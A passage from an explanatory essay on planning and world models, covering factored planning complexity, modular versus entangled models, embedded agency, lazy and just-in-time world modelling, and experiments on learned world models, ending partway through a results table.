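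The algorithm first allows each variable to change at most once. It lists every possible timetable of actions for each variable, then looks for a set of timetables that fit together. It finds none, because a package has to be both loaded and unloaded, so it then allows two changes. Now one of package A's timetables is "load at time 1, unload at time 5", which fits a rocket timetable of "fly at time 3". The fuel's timetable has to include the same flight at the same time. The algorithm checks timetables against each other only where the causal graph has a link, so it never compares the two packages' timetables.

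The eight-package problem has n = 10 variables, and at most a = 4 actions affect any one of them. The algorithm allows nδ = 20 time slots, so each entry in a timetable has 20 × 4 = 80 possibilities. A timetable has two entries, which gives 80^2 = 6,400 timetables for each variable. Because the graph is a tree, the algorithm only has to compare timetables in pairs. That takes about 6,400^2 comparisons for each variable, or 4×10^8 in all. If the tree-width were 3, it would have to compare them in groups of four, which would take 10 × 6,400^4, or about 2×10^16, comparisons. At a billion comparisons per second, a computer would need less than half a second for the tree and more than six months for the graph of tree-width 3.

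In general, the algorithm takes time O(n(nδa)^(wδ+δ)), where O means that constant factors are left out. The number of variables isn't in the exponent, so the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if w and δ stay fixed. But w and δ are multiplied together in the exponent.

The formula gives a worst-case bound, which for small problems is larger than the number of states. The world with eight packages has only 26,244 states, so a breadth-first search that skips states it has already visited would finish almost at once. The bound drops below the number of states at about 20 packages. With 50 packages, there are about 3×10^24 states, and the bound is about 1.6×10^12. Subgoals can greatly reduce the search in large problems, but the resulting plan may have up to n times as many actions as the shortest one.

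The bound also applies to Bäckström and Jonsson's row of light switches, where considering the switches in the wrong order led to a plan of more than two million moves. The row's causal graph has a tree-width of at most 3, however long the row is, and the shortest plan moves each switch just once. For 40 switches the bound is about 1.6×10^9, so a factored planner could avoid the bad plan without guessing the right order.

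Brafman and Domshlak explicitly link separability to subgoals, writing that hierarchical planning works well only where "one component's value has little direct and indirect influence" on the others. In other problems, they say, programs that build hierarchies find little or nothing to separate, and backtracking between the parts can take more computation than solving the whole problem at once. This is close to Daniel C's second assertion, but it is about the world being planned for.

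### Teams that rarely need to coordinate

Local depth is a poor measure for long journeys. If a truck has to drive along 50 stretches of road, its position changes 50 times, and the exponent in the bound is at least 100. Yet the other trucks' plans depend only on where and when it picks up or drops off a package they might also handle, not on which roads it takes.

Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *From One to Many*, use this observation to plan for teams of agents. They divide each agent's actions into internal ones, such as driving, and public ones, such as loading a package that another truck may have delivered. The planner first chooses each agent's public actions and their order. These actions serve as subgoals. The planner then checks that they are consistent across the team, and that each agent can get from one of its public actions to the next using only its internal actions.

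Planning time grows exponentially only with how tightly the agents are coupled. Two numbers measure this coupling: the tree-width of a graph showing which agents affect which others, and the largest number of public actions any one agent must take. If both stay fixed, planning time grows polynomially with the number of agents. Adding 50 more stretches of road does not change either number. The result assumes that planning for one agent is easy. If a single agent's problem is nearly as big as the team's, splitting the problem up gains nothing.

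What the agents tell each other greatly affects how many of them the planner must consider together. In the first version of the method, a truck announces that it will load a package at a certain time, and the planner has to consider together all the agents that might deliver the package or take it away. This can link every agent to every other, even if each depends directly on only a few. In the improved version, the truck also names the agent that must deliver the package and the time of delivery. This increases the number of possible announcements, but each agent that delivers packages has to check only the requests addressed to it. In some problems, this reduces the tree-width from roughly the number of agents to 1.

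### Where low tree-width is not enough

A world can have a very simple causal graph and still be hard to plan in, because the same parts may have to interact many times. In a binary counter, each digit passes a carry only to the next, so the graph can be a chain, with tree-width 1. But counting through every 30-digit binary number changes the last digit more than a billion times.

*Planning over Chain Causal Graphs for Variables with Domains of Size 5* (2014) shows that planning is NP-hard even if the causal graph is a chain and each variable has only five possible values. *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* (2011) proves a similar result for loop-free graphs whose variables have only two values. An earlier paper by Brafman and Domshlak, *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, shows that those two-valued problems become tractable if only a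 limited number of variables can directly affect any one variable. Hubie Chen and Omer Giménez proved in 2008 that, without some extra condition of this kind, planning is guaranteed to be tractable only if the causal graph splits into disconnected pieces of limited size, a structure that real worlds rarely have.

Fabre, Jezequel and colleagues (2010), in *Cost-Optimal Factored Planning*, ran into the same difficulty with a planner they built. Each part of the problem keeps the set of all its workable plans and sends its neighbours a summary of the actions they share. These summaries can grow exponentially even when the parts are small and form a tree. The planner is guaranteed to run in polynomial time if each part's plans also contain no more than a fixed number of shared actions, and if each part is easy to plan for on its own. But it also solves some problems in polynomial time without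 any such limit, so Fabre and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew what makes a problem suitable for splitting.

They also thought that most standard test problems were unsuitable, although their evidence was mainly that they had tried to split them and failed. Many of the problems involve moving objects around a road network. The natural parts are the places, but the part for each place has to include which objects are there, so the parts grow with the number of objects. In problems about pumping liquids through pipelines, the network divided neatly, but the planner couldn't solve even the smallest competition problem in reasonable time. The summaries grew exponentially with the number of different liquids.

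A problem can be tractable without being easy to split. Iterated Width solved most single-goal versions of standard test problems without splitting them into parts. Fabre and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks were unusual because each covers one narrow aspect of a real application. They thought that planning a company's deliveries, stock and production together would offer more natural places to divide the problem, but they didn't test this.

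### A modular world, a modular model and a modular network

The word "modular" can describe the world, the model of it, or the system that implements the model, and a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to another.

The rocket's world is modular, however anyone describes it, because the packages don't affect each other. With two packages, the world has 36 states, and someone could number them from 1 to 36 and write a table showing where each action leads from each state. The table would predict perfectly, but it would be an entangled model, because nothing in it would show that there are two packages, let alone that they are independent.

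Fabre and colleagues found a less artificial example in the dining philosophers problem. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. The problem is to find out whether they can all get stuck waiting for each other. Each philosopher interacts only with the nearest forks, so the causal graph ought to be roughly a ring. But the standard version, which a program had translated from another language, used synchronisation that in effect linked every part to every other. When the researchers rewrote it by hand, the tree-width fell to 2, and their planner's running time grew only polynomially with the number of philosophers. Daniel C is right that planners can't choose which parts of a problem are independent, but whoever builds the model can hide or reveal that independence.

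A modular model also doesn't need physically separate modules. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols, each combining the outputs of five independent hidden processes. The network received each symbol as a single number from 0 to 431, with no indication of its five components. To predict the next symbol, it could track all combinations of the processes together, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 10.

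The networks learned to track the processes separately. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in a network's internal activity, compared with the 135 expected if it had tracked their combinations. Each process had its own set of directions, at right angles to those of the others, so an observer could read one without interference from the rest. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. These were ordinary transformers that nobody had divided into sub-networks, so the modularity was entirely in how they represented the data.

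Daniel C's assertion is about the model, while the planning theorems are about a description of the world that already lists separate variables. Proving that a world divides neatly into parts would not establish the assertion, nor would it be refuted by finding that a network has no separate components.

### Planning with an entangled model

A planner might be able to use subgoals even if its world model is a black box that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It would search for a way to reach the subgoal, then start a new search from the resulting state. This would give the full reduction in computation from shortening the horizon, because that reduction depends on the model's predictions and not on how the model produces them. So subgoals, like planning itself, don't strictly require a modular world model.

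The planner needs some way to recognise when it has reached the subgoal. "The guest is at the airport by nine" is true in an enormous number of complete states, with different weather, clothes and presents. If a black-box world model represents each state by a meaningless code, the planner needs a separate test that picks out the codes in which the guest is at the airport. This requires much less than high modularity, because the test only has to detect one condition, and the model doesn't have to represent anything else separately.

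Choosing subgoals in advance is harder, because the planner has to find out whether the present and the train interact before treating them separately. If it has a way to change a single fact in the black box's input, it can vary the facts one at a time and check whether the predictions change. With 1,000 facts and 100 actions, that takes about 100,000 queries for a single starting state. But some facts matter only in combination, as when a missed train is a problem only if the bus is also cancelled. Testing every pair of facts would take about 50 million queries, and larger combinations would take far more.

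A planner that kept the results of these experiments would be building a causal graph, so it would have a modular model alongside the entangled one. If it discarded the results, it would have to repeat the experiments or risk choosing subgoals that interfere with each other. Modular knowledge therefore seems useful in practice, but the planner could keep it in its own records, or in learned habits about which subgoals usually work, and the world model itself could stay entangled.

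Subgoals can also work when nearly everything interacts, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A disk can move only if all the smaller disks are out of the way, so the causal graph links every disk to every other and the tree-width is as high as it can be. The smallest disk also has to move 2^(m−1) times in a puzzle with m disks, so the local depth is very large. A factored planner would do very badly. A hierarchical planner does well because large disks never block smaller ones, so it can put the largest disk in place first and then move the others without disturbing it. This suggests that subgoals need a workable order more than independence. Brafman and Domshlak's remark about hierarchies is therefore too strong as a general rule, though the Tower of Hanoi is an unusually orderly puzzle.

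Size is a better argument for modular models. Shai and colleagues point out that a model that tracks every combination never loses accuracy, but it grows exponentially with the number of parts. For 20 independent parts with three states each, it needs about 3.5 billion dimensions, compared with 40 for a model that tracks the parts separately. No agent could store a model of a city that tracked every combination. The need for a smaller model comes from prediction, so it would apply even to an agent that never set a subgoal.

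Compactness doesn't guarantee separable parts, however. A reversible formula could scramble the 40 numbers in the separate model so that each new number depends on all the old ones. The 40 new numbers would contain the same information, but no small group of them would describe any one part. Something other than size has to explain why a trained network would use the unscrambled version.

### Do world models converge on modular form?

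Thane Ruthenis thinks that capable AI systems will end up with modular world models whether or not anyone designs them that way. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) relies partly on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are efficient, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. For example, trees have enough in common that almost any agent that deals with them would save effort by having a concept of a tree.

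Ruthenis also argues that when two complicated systems in a mind work together, they tend to develop a channel with a stable format, much as two computer programs do. An agent's planner has to be able to use any fact in the world model, because nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter for a goal. The agent's learned habits and rules of thumb have to draw on the same facts. If each concept were stored in a different format, or if the formats kept changing, the planner, habits and rules would stop working. Ruthenis therefore expects a single world model made of many consistently formatted pieces. This would favour the unscrambled version of the 40 numbers, since a simple rule of thumb can use it more easily.

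The case for a *single* model is that everything is connected. If an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with them, the argument may affect their chess, so the AI needs to combine what it knows about both. Modularity, however, depends on most things not affecting each other. These can both be true if there are many connections but each is narrow. For example, the argument might affect the chess game only through how distracted the opponent is. Ruthenis doesn't try to measure whether real connections are that narrow.

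Ruthenis also gives evidence against the idea. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked about the tower, the model answered as if it stood in Rome, but when they asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. Edits to facts about cheese likewise didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. This suggests that the model had no single place for each fact. Ruthenis proposes that either researchers hadn't yet found the right structure or a unified world model becomes useful only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but the second makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any system that fails to confirm it could be dismissed as not capable enough.

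*Research Agenda* (2025) presents a later version of the argument, which starts from how people understand complex things. Human working memory holds only a few items, yet people understand cells, economies and large computer programs by breaking each one into parts, understanding the parts, and then treating each part as a unit. Ruthenis infers that the world itself must be divisible in this way, or the method wouldn't work. Ruthenis adds that the shortest complete description of the world would have the same layered form, because it would never store the same information twice. For example, if a train is late, a good description records the delay once instead of repeating it for every passenger.

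The most serious objection to the claim about the shortest description is that, if the laws of physics are simple and deterministic, the shortest description of the world might be those laws plus a starting state. That description contains no trains or passengers, and it would be useless for planning because nobody could run it forward fast enough to predict what happens on Saturday. Layers could still shorten the description if the starting state is complicated, or if chance keeps adding new information. But an agent with limited computing power needs trains and passengers in its model even if they make the description longer. So the better reason to expect layers is that they make prediction feasible, which the compression argument doesn't establish.

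Shai and colleagues provide some experimental support for convergence. They also trained transformers on data in which the hidden processes were not fully independent, so that tracking them separately made the predictions worse. The networks still tracked them separately at first, and added dimensions for the interactions only later in training. Something in ordinary training therefore favours separate parts, even when they make predictions less accurate. But the experiments used five small artificial processes, and the networks only had to predict the next symbol, which is much simpler than modelling a railway.

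Even if world models become modular, they may not all divide the world in the same way. Ruthenis points out that someone who sorts people by country arrives at different concepts from someone who sorts them by profession, and that neither set can be built out of the other. A commenter on the 2023 post argued that the divisions an AI learns will depend on how people train it. Ruthenis replied that an AI would learn only the divisions it has a use for, and conceded that "human values" might be too muddled to correspond to a single concept. This is a serious problem for designers who want to find one particular concept inside an AI. It is less serious for a planner, which can keep several ways of dividing the world and use whichever suits its goal. The planner still has to pick a suitable one, since sorting people by country doesn't help much in finding a plumber.

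## How can an agent plan in a world too large to model in full?

The wedding guest is part of the world in which she plans, so an exact model of that world would have to include every detail of her, including the model itself. The model would need to be as big as she is, but it has to fit inside her head. Researchers call an agent in this position an *embedded agent*. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the problems such an agent faces in a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

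MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that an agent embedded in its environment can't straightforwardly hold an exact model of it, think through the consequences of every action, or keep in mind every environment it might be in. An agent bigger than its environment could do all three. Some exact models are also impossible because the world can react to them. For example, no map of a planned road can be right if the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong.

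An agent can run out of time as well as space. Even an agent that knew the laws of physics and the world's starting state could work out only a few of their consequences. Lazy modelling mainly helps with the shortage of time. MIRI describes a similar problem in ordinary reasoning, where an agent with limited processing power must rely mostly on rough models and decide when to switch to a more accurate one.

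The big world hypothesis holds that the world is always larger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so in principle an agent could exist there as a pattern of cells. It would occupy a finite number of cells, which would limit its memory, and it could never produce some sequences of observations and actions. Adding cells to the agent would raise the limit but not remove it, because the grid would still be larger.

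Lewandowski and colleagues also proved that an embedded agent that ever stops learning does worse than it could. The proof covers only agents whose goal is to behave in ways that are complex yet predictable from their own past. Formally, such an agent maximises the length of the shortest program that produces its future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that produces that behaviour when given the past as input. This goal is unusual, so the proof is not a strong argument against keeping one crude model. A traveller who only wants to reach Lisbon might do well with a model she never revises. The experiments don't settle the question either, because their agents observed only their own actions.

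The Game of Life also shows how a small agent can predict part of an infinite world. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the agent can predict a cell's colour from the cells near it and ignore the rest of the grid. It needs to know 9 cells to predict one step ahead, 25 cells (a 5×5 square) for two steps, and 40,401 cells (a 201×201 square) for 100 steps.

### Computing only what the question needs

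Lazy evaluation is a programming technique in which the computer works out a value only when it is needed. The computer usually also stores the answer, which can matter as much as the waiting. Suppose a program finds a cell's colour by requesting the colours of nine cells one step earlier, each of which requires nine more requests. Going back 100 steps without storing anything would take more than 10^95 requests. But there are only about 1.4 million different combinations of cell and time, so a program that stores its answers can finish quickly.

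Wentworth has suggested writing causal models as programs of this kind. Each line defines a variable in terms of others, and a model can call on other models, including altered copies of itself. Here is a small model of the trains to the airport, which run every half hour:

- delay(1) = 25 minutes
- delay(n) = delay(n − 1) − 10 minutes, or 0 if that is negative
- arrival(n) = 8:00 + 30 × (n − 1) minutes + delay(n)
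- passengers(n) = 150 + 4 × delay(n)

These four lines describe an endless series of trains. The guest, who has to be at the airport by nine, asks when the third train arrives. Its delay depends on the second train's, which depends on the first's, so the program computes all three. The first is 25 minutes late, the second is 15 minutes late, and the third is 5 minutes late, arriving at 9:05, which is too late for her. She then asks about the second train, whose delay is already stored, and learns that it arrives at 8:45. The program never counts the passengers or computes anything about a fourth train. If it had to compute every value before answering, it would never answer, because the series is endless.

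She can also ask what would happen if the railway got the second train back on schedule. The program copies the model and sets delay(2) to 0 in the copy, where the third train then arrives at 9:00. When a variable is set this way, its usual causes no longer affect it, but it still affects other variables. A planner needs this ability because considering an action means asking what would follow if some variable were different.

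Wentworth's longer example is an electronic circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. He describes one kind of logic gate, builds a small adder out of references to that gate, and chains 32 copies together. The description stays short because the circuit repeats itself. He thinks much of the world repeats itself in the same way, so that we can adapt a model of one car to another.

Lazy evaluation saves less computation when a query depends on more of the model. A query about the thousandth train makes the program work back through the other 999, even though the delays disappeared at the fourth. If every variable depended on every other, a lazy program would compute everything, so lazy evaluation relies on the modularity discussed in the previous section. The program also starts with a list of which variables depend on which. Lazy evaluation only selects which entries in that list to compute, so it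 can't discover missing ones.

### Deciding in advance what to leave out

A lazy agent puts off computing a detail until it needs it, so it can still work out the number of passengers on the third train. *Abstraction* removes details altogether. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* describes it as throwing away information while still allowing reliable predictions about some things. A street map of New York omits the potholes and water mains, which can't be recovered from the map, but it still gives the distance from Times Square to a museum. *Compression* means using fewer bits for each state. It can be lossless if the world is repetitive enough, but it usually discards something, so in practice it overlaps with abstraction.

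In *Planning in 8 Tokens*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested how few bits a planner needs to encode each image. Their planner steers a robot towards a place shown in a photograph. It tries sequences of movements in a learned world model, compares the final view predicted for each with the photograph, and gradually improves the sequence. A standard method encodes each view as 784 tokens, or units of code. Kim and colleagues used 8 tokens of 16 bits each, for a total of 128 bits per image.

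Planning one route took 4.8 seconds instead of 179, but the error in the planned routes was 9% higher on one collection of robot journeys and 31% higher on another. A rival encoding with 64 tokens had larger errors on both, so it matters which information an encoding keeps as well as how much. Kim and colleagues built their encoder on top of a network that already recognised the content of images, which led it to keep objects and layout and drop textures and lighting. When they let further training change that network, the routes got worse.

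This approach compresses the world without tailoring the compression to the goal. The planner predicts all eight tokens at every step, whatever its destination, and what the encoder discards was fixed before anyone specified a goal. A robot that later had to find the wall with the roughest texture couldn't do so, because the encoder would already have discarded the texture.

An agent can also restrict its model to certain places. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Most learned models predict the whole next state from the current state and an action, and small errors build up when the agent feeds one prediction into the next. The agent in this paper has a list of subgoals and learns a model for each that covers only the surrounding area. Given a nearby state, the model predicts the reward the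 agent should collect on its way to the subgoal and a discount factor that is smaller for longer or less certain trips, but not the states along the way.

The agent then plans among the subgoals. The value of subgoal g is the maximum of r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) × v(g′) over the neighbouring subgoals g′, where r is the reward on the way to g′, Γ is the discount over the same steps and v(g′) is the value of g′. Suppose the discount is 1% per step and the only reward is 1 point at the goal. A doorway 20 steps from the goal is worth 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82. Another doorway 10 steps before that is worth 0.99^10 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74. The agent can update these values with a few multiplications, however many states lie between the doorways. It then uses them to give itself a small bonus for moves towards more valuable places, but it can still find a route that avoids the subgoals.

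The method learned faster than the same learner without planning, both in a maze of four rooms and in two games about steering a ball past obstacles. It still helped when the models were wrong by up to 20% in places, although very inaccurate models led the agent to a poor route. When the learner was a neural network, the method worked only after Lo and colleagues limited the size of the bonuses.

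A further test shows how a fixed choice of subgoals can hurt an agent's performance. After the agent had learned the shorter of two routes, the experimenters put a pool of lava on it. Agents with subgoals on the other route switched quickly. Agents with no subgoals near either route switched most slowly, because their models could not pass information about the lava from one room to the next. But when the only subgoals were on the longer route, the agent settled for that route even before the lava appeared. Lo and colleagues supplied the subgoals and trained the local models beforehand, so the agent did not choose which areas to model.

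### The details people keep in mind

People seem to decide afresh for each task what to include in their model of the world. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule for how they do it. Someone crossing a cluttered living room might think about the coffee table and ignore the couch. Ho and colleagues call such a selection of causes and effects a *construal*. Its value is how well the plan a person would make with it would work in the real room, minus 1 for each item the construal includes.

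In their experiments, the real room was a maze on a screen, and each step subtracted 1 point. Suppose a construal with three obstacles leads to a 14-step route. Its value is −14 for the steps and −3 for the obstacles, or −17. Including all seven obstacles gives the same route but a value of −21. Leaving out one of the three leads to a 20-step route and a value of −22. The construal with three obstacles is therefore the best, and in general an obstacle is worth including only if it saves more than one step.

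In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes, each with seven movable obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles by whether their rule would probably include them or leave them out. This division matched people's ratings fairly well but far from perfectly. The rule also predicted how accurately and confidently people remembered where obstacles had been. When obstacles were invisible until people moved the mouse over them, it predicted which ones people uncovered and for how long.

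Ho and colleagues also tested whether people simply remember whatever lies near their route. They designed mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but important for finding it, and people tended to remember those too. One group of other volunteers looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and another followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route without having to plan. Neither group's memories fully accounted for the planners' memories. The researchers also compared their rule with ten alternatives, including several kinds of search and various distances on the screen. On each of their nine measures, the rule was either the most or the second most harmful factor to remove from the combined model's predictions.

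These results show that people's attention is selective in roughly the way the rule requires, but they don't show how people achieve this. To calculate the predictions, the researchers solved the maze with every possible construal. Seven obstacles give 2^7 = 128 construals, and 30 would give more than a billion. Ho and colleagues said they were not describing a mental procedure. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that the rule had also been tested only in simple settings, and then applies it to driving, where a driver who thinks only about the car being overtaken may hit another one in the passing lane.

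### Adding details during the simulation

Finding the best construal has a paradoxical cost. To know exactly how good a simplified picture is, the planner has to test its plan in the full world, and by then it might as well have planned with the full world to begin with. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, took this as a reason to think that people never search for the best construal. In their model, a person starts with almost nothing in mind and adds objects while imagining the journey, repeating a short loop:

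1. *Simulate.* Imagine the next step of the current plan.
2. *Look ahead.* Check that step against the actual scene to see whether anything is in the way.
3. *Encode.* Add any such object to the mental picture, and perhaps forget objects that haven't mattered for a while.

In the maze, the simulated person starts with a model that contains only the start, the goal and the cross-shaped wall that appears in every maze. They plan a route through this model with a noisy version of A* and follow it one square at a time. If an obstacle blocks the next square, they add it to the model and plan again from their current position. They never add obstacles on routes they don't try. This is almost purely lazy world modelling, because the current plan alone determines which obstacles are added.

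Chen and colleagues tested both accounts against the earlier maze data and two new experiments in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through obstacles. The numbers are correlations with people's responses, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Experiment | What people did | Just in time | Best construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1C | Recalled obstacles after planning | 0.95 | 0.93 |
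| 1D | Uncovered hidden obstacles while planning | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 1E | The same, in different mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 2A | Recalled obstacles after predicting the ball's fall | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2B | The same, with scenes designed to separate the accounts | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The accounts make very similar predictions for Experiments 1C and 2A, so those experiments hardly distinguish them. The gaps in 1D and 1E are larger, partly because the obstacles were hidden. Nobody could have known which obstacles belonged in the best construal before uncovering some of them, so a step-by-step account was bound to have an advantage.

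Experiment 2B is more convincing. Some of its scenes contained an obstacle that the ball was certain to hit but that made no difference to where it landed, so the best construal leaves it out. Others contained an obstacle that the ball would hit only about half the time but that changed where it landed whenever it did, so the best construal gives it a high priority. The 50 participants did the opposite, remembering the obstacle that was certain to be hit better than the one that mattered, as the just-in-time model predicts. Chen and colleagues kept the model's settings from 2A rather than tuning them to these results. However, the experiment is about predicting a fall, whereas Ho and colleagues proposed their rule for planning.

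To test whether the loop is efficient as well as humanlike, Chen and colleagues ran it in 40 randomly generated grid worlds. They compared it with a planner that included every object, one that included a random selection, and one that looked for the best construal. They scored each method as V = −(length of route) − α × (states examined in the search) − β × (objects kept in memory), where α and β set how heavily computation and memory count against the score.

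The just-in-time planner had the highest score under most combinations of penalties for computation and memory use. Searching for the best construal scored highest only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for memory. When the penalty was large for computation and small for memory, including every object from the start scored highest, probably because that planner searches only once, while the just-in-time planner has to search again each time it meets an object it had left out. Just-in-time planning is therefore useful when storing details is a greater burden than replanning. That is the case for a person who can hold only a few objects in mind, but it may not be for a computer with plenty of memory.

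The just-in-time planner also represented fewer objects, on average, than the best construal contains. The best construal has to include any obstacle that would block an otherwise promising route. A planner that happens to start along a different route never needs to represent that obstacle.

### Causes the planner never meets

The loop relies on two features of these tasks that Chen and colleagues point out. Objects affect each other only when they are close together, so looking just ahead of the simulated path is enough to find what matters. The scene also stays in view, so the planner can look again whenever it needs to.

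Suppose instead that a gate blocks a corridor and that a lever in a distant room opens it. The planner reaches the gate in its simulation, adds it to its construal and looks for another route. It never adds the lever, because no route it considers passes the lever. If the gate is the only way through, the planner will conclude that the goal cannot be reached. A search for the best construal would include the lever, but only because it starts from a complete model that already includes the lever's effect.

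Hidden causes are just as troublesome. The guest can imagine her whole journey, including the check-in desk, without noticing that her passport has expired, because the passport is in a drawer and the scene she imagines doesn't include its expiry date. She discovers the problem on Saturday, when the airline turns her away, and may miss the wedding. Finding the obstacle during a simulation would have required only a little extra planning.

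A lazy planner can cope with a physically distant cause if its model contains the connection, but it can't find an unknown connection by looking at the next square. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues added teleporters to the falling-ball task. A ball that touched the entrance reappeared at the exit, so swapping the entrance and exit sent it past completely different obstacles in a scene that looked almost the same. People remembered obstacles 69% of the time if the ball would hit them, and did no better than chance on the others. Because they knew how the teleporters worked, they could continue simulating the ball from the exit.

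The tests were also easy because nothing moved except the object participants were following, there were at most a dozen or so obstacles, and the instructions specified which object to follow. Chen and colleagues expect that people in familiar places combine looking ahead with what they remember, such as the landmarks of their home town. Similarly, a guest whom an airline once turned away will check her passport before she plans anything else.

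### Writing a new model for each question

A planner that can search its memory for relevant facts doesn't need to keep them all in view. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses a language model to write a small program for each question. The program contains only the variables that seem relevant, and the system runs it to get an answer, then writes a new one for the next question. This differs from lazy evaluation, which leaves parts of an existing program uncomputed until they are needed.

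The questions were about sporting contests. In one example, Alice used to row at school, she and Elaine have beaten Carmen and David, and Elaine had one of the older oars. The questions are how strong Elaine is and who will win the next race. The language model first translates the observations and questions into code, leaving gaps for variables it hasn't defined. It then lists relevant background facts, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and writes a graph of which variables depend on which. From these it writes a complete program. At the translation and background stages, it produces several versions and keeps the one it scores highest. A standard algorithm then runs the program many times with random values, discards every run that contradicts the observations, and estimates the answer from the remaining runs.

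In the first two experiments, each with about 80 people, participants judged contests in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the third, 20 people judged scenarios with commentary added by another 20, who brought in injuries, performance-enhancing drugs and other factors the researchers had not planned for. A model written in advance would have had no variable for most of these. The system's answers matched people's judgements about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. The same language model matched people's judgements less closely when it answered directly, with or without reasoning in words first.

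Wong and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the best current models would benefit from writing a program. It also measured how closely answers matched people's, not whether they were correct. The system predicted results but did not have to plan, and the examples in its instructions included programs for the other two sports, which have a similar structure.

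Still, the design is a working example of modular knowledge alongside a world model that may be entangled. The system builds the small program only when it is needed to answer a question. The program has a line for each variable and a graph of their connections, regardless of how the language model that wrote it stores its own knowledge.

The result then depends on retrieving the right facts. The language model scores its own lists of background facts for relevance, but the only test of the finished program is whether it runs. If the system omits the fact that a rower is injured, the program will still run and return consistent probabilities, but they will assume that every rower is healthy.

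## Do learned world models have reusable parts?

The programs in Wong and colleagues' system had separate parts because a language model wrote them one variable at a time. Most learned world models are neural networks, which learn from recordings instead of being written part by part. If what they learn has reusable parts, a model that has learned how a robot moves in one task should be able to use that knowledge in another.

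A typical learned world model consists of two networks. The *encoder* compresses a camera image into a latent state, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The *predictor* uses the whole latent state and an action to predict the next latent state. Designers train both networks on recorded episodes by comparing each prediction with the encoder's latent state for the next image. An agent can plan with such a model much as Kim and colleagues' robot did, by comparing predicted latent states with that of a goal image. A common way to search for a good sequence of actions is the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly generates sequences similar to the best ones so far.

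This training favours accurate predictions on the recordings, whether or not the model has separate parts. Imagine a robot on a line of numbered squares with a block on square 10. In every recording, the robot starts to the left of the block and steps right until it reaches the block. Two rules fit these recordings. One is that the robot's new position is its old position plus its movement. The other is that a robot to the left of the block always ends up one square further right, whatever action it takes. A planner using the second rule would predict that a robot stepping left from square 3 ends up on square 4 instead of square 2.

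*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. Suppose the recorded action in state z is always π(z), the choice of a fixed policy π. A predictor that ignores the action it is given and always returns the true result of π(z) makes no errors on the recordings. But it is useless for planning, because it predicts the same result for every action the planner compares.

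A network doesn't have to learn such a shortcut. Shai and colleagues' transformers tracked independent processes separately without being instructed to. We therefore need experiments to find out whether world models learn reusable rules.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam and colleagues created eight variants of four standard simulated tasks by giving them new goals. In Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a fixed position, while in Avoid-T the same agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. The researchers checked that nearly all the individual positions, angles and actions in each variant fell within the range of the original recordings, so only the combinations were unusual.

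They tested five models that learn from images, each trained only on the original task:

- LeWorldModel (LeWM) has the typical design described above.
- The Sensorimotor World Model has a similar design, but its training includes an extra exercise, which is to work out from two successive latent states what action came between them.
- DINO-WM uses an encoder that had already learned from a large collection of images, and trains only the predictor.
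- DriftWorld and IRASim generate pictures of the future.

For comparison, they also trained networks that received the true positions and angles instead of images. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a planner using each model reached the goal. The last column is for one of the networks that received true positions and angles.

| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True positions |
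|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** (go through a gap) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| Follow a set route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T (turn the block the other way) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Anti-goal (push the block away) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
| **Insert-Peg** (put a peg in a slot) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
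| Avoid-Peg (move around the slot) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg (pull the peg out) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| **Cube** (pick up and move a cube) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop (move without the cube) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (grip by the edges) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

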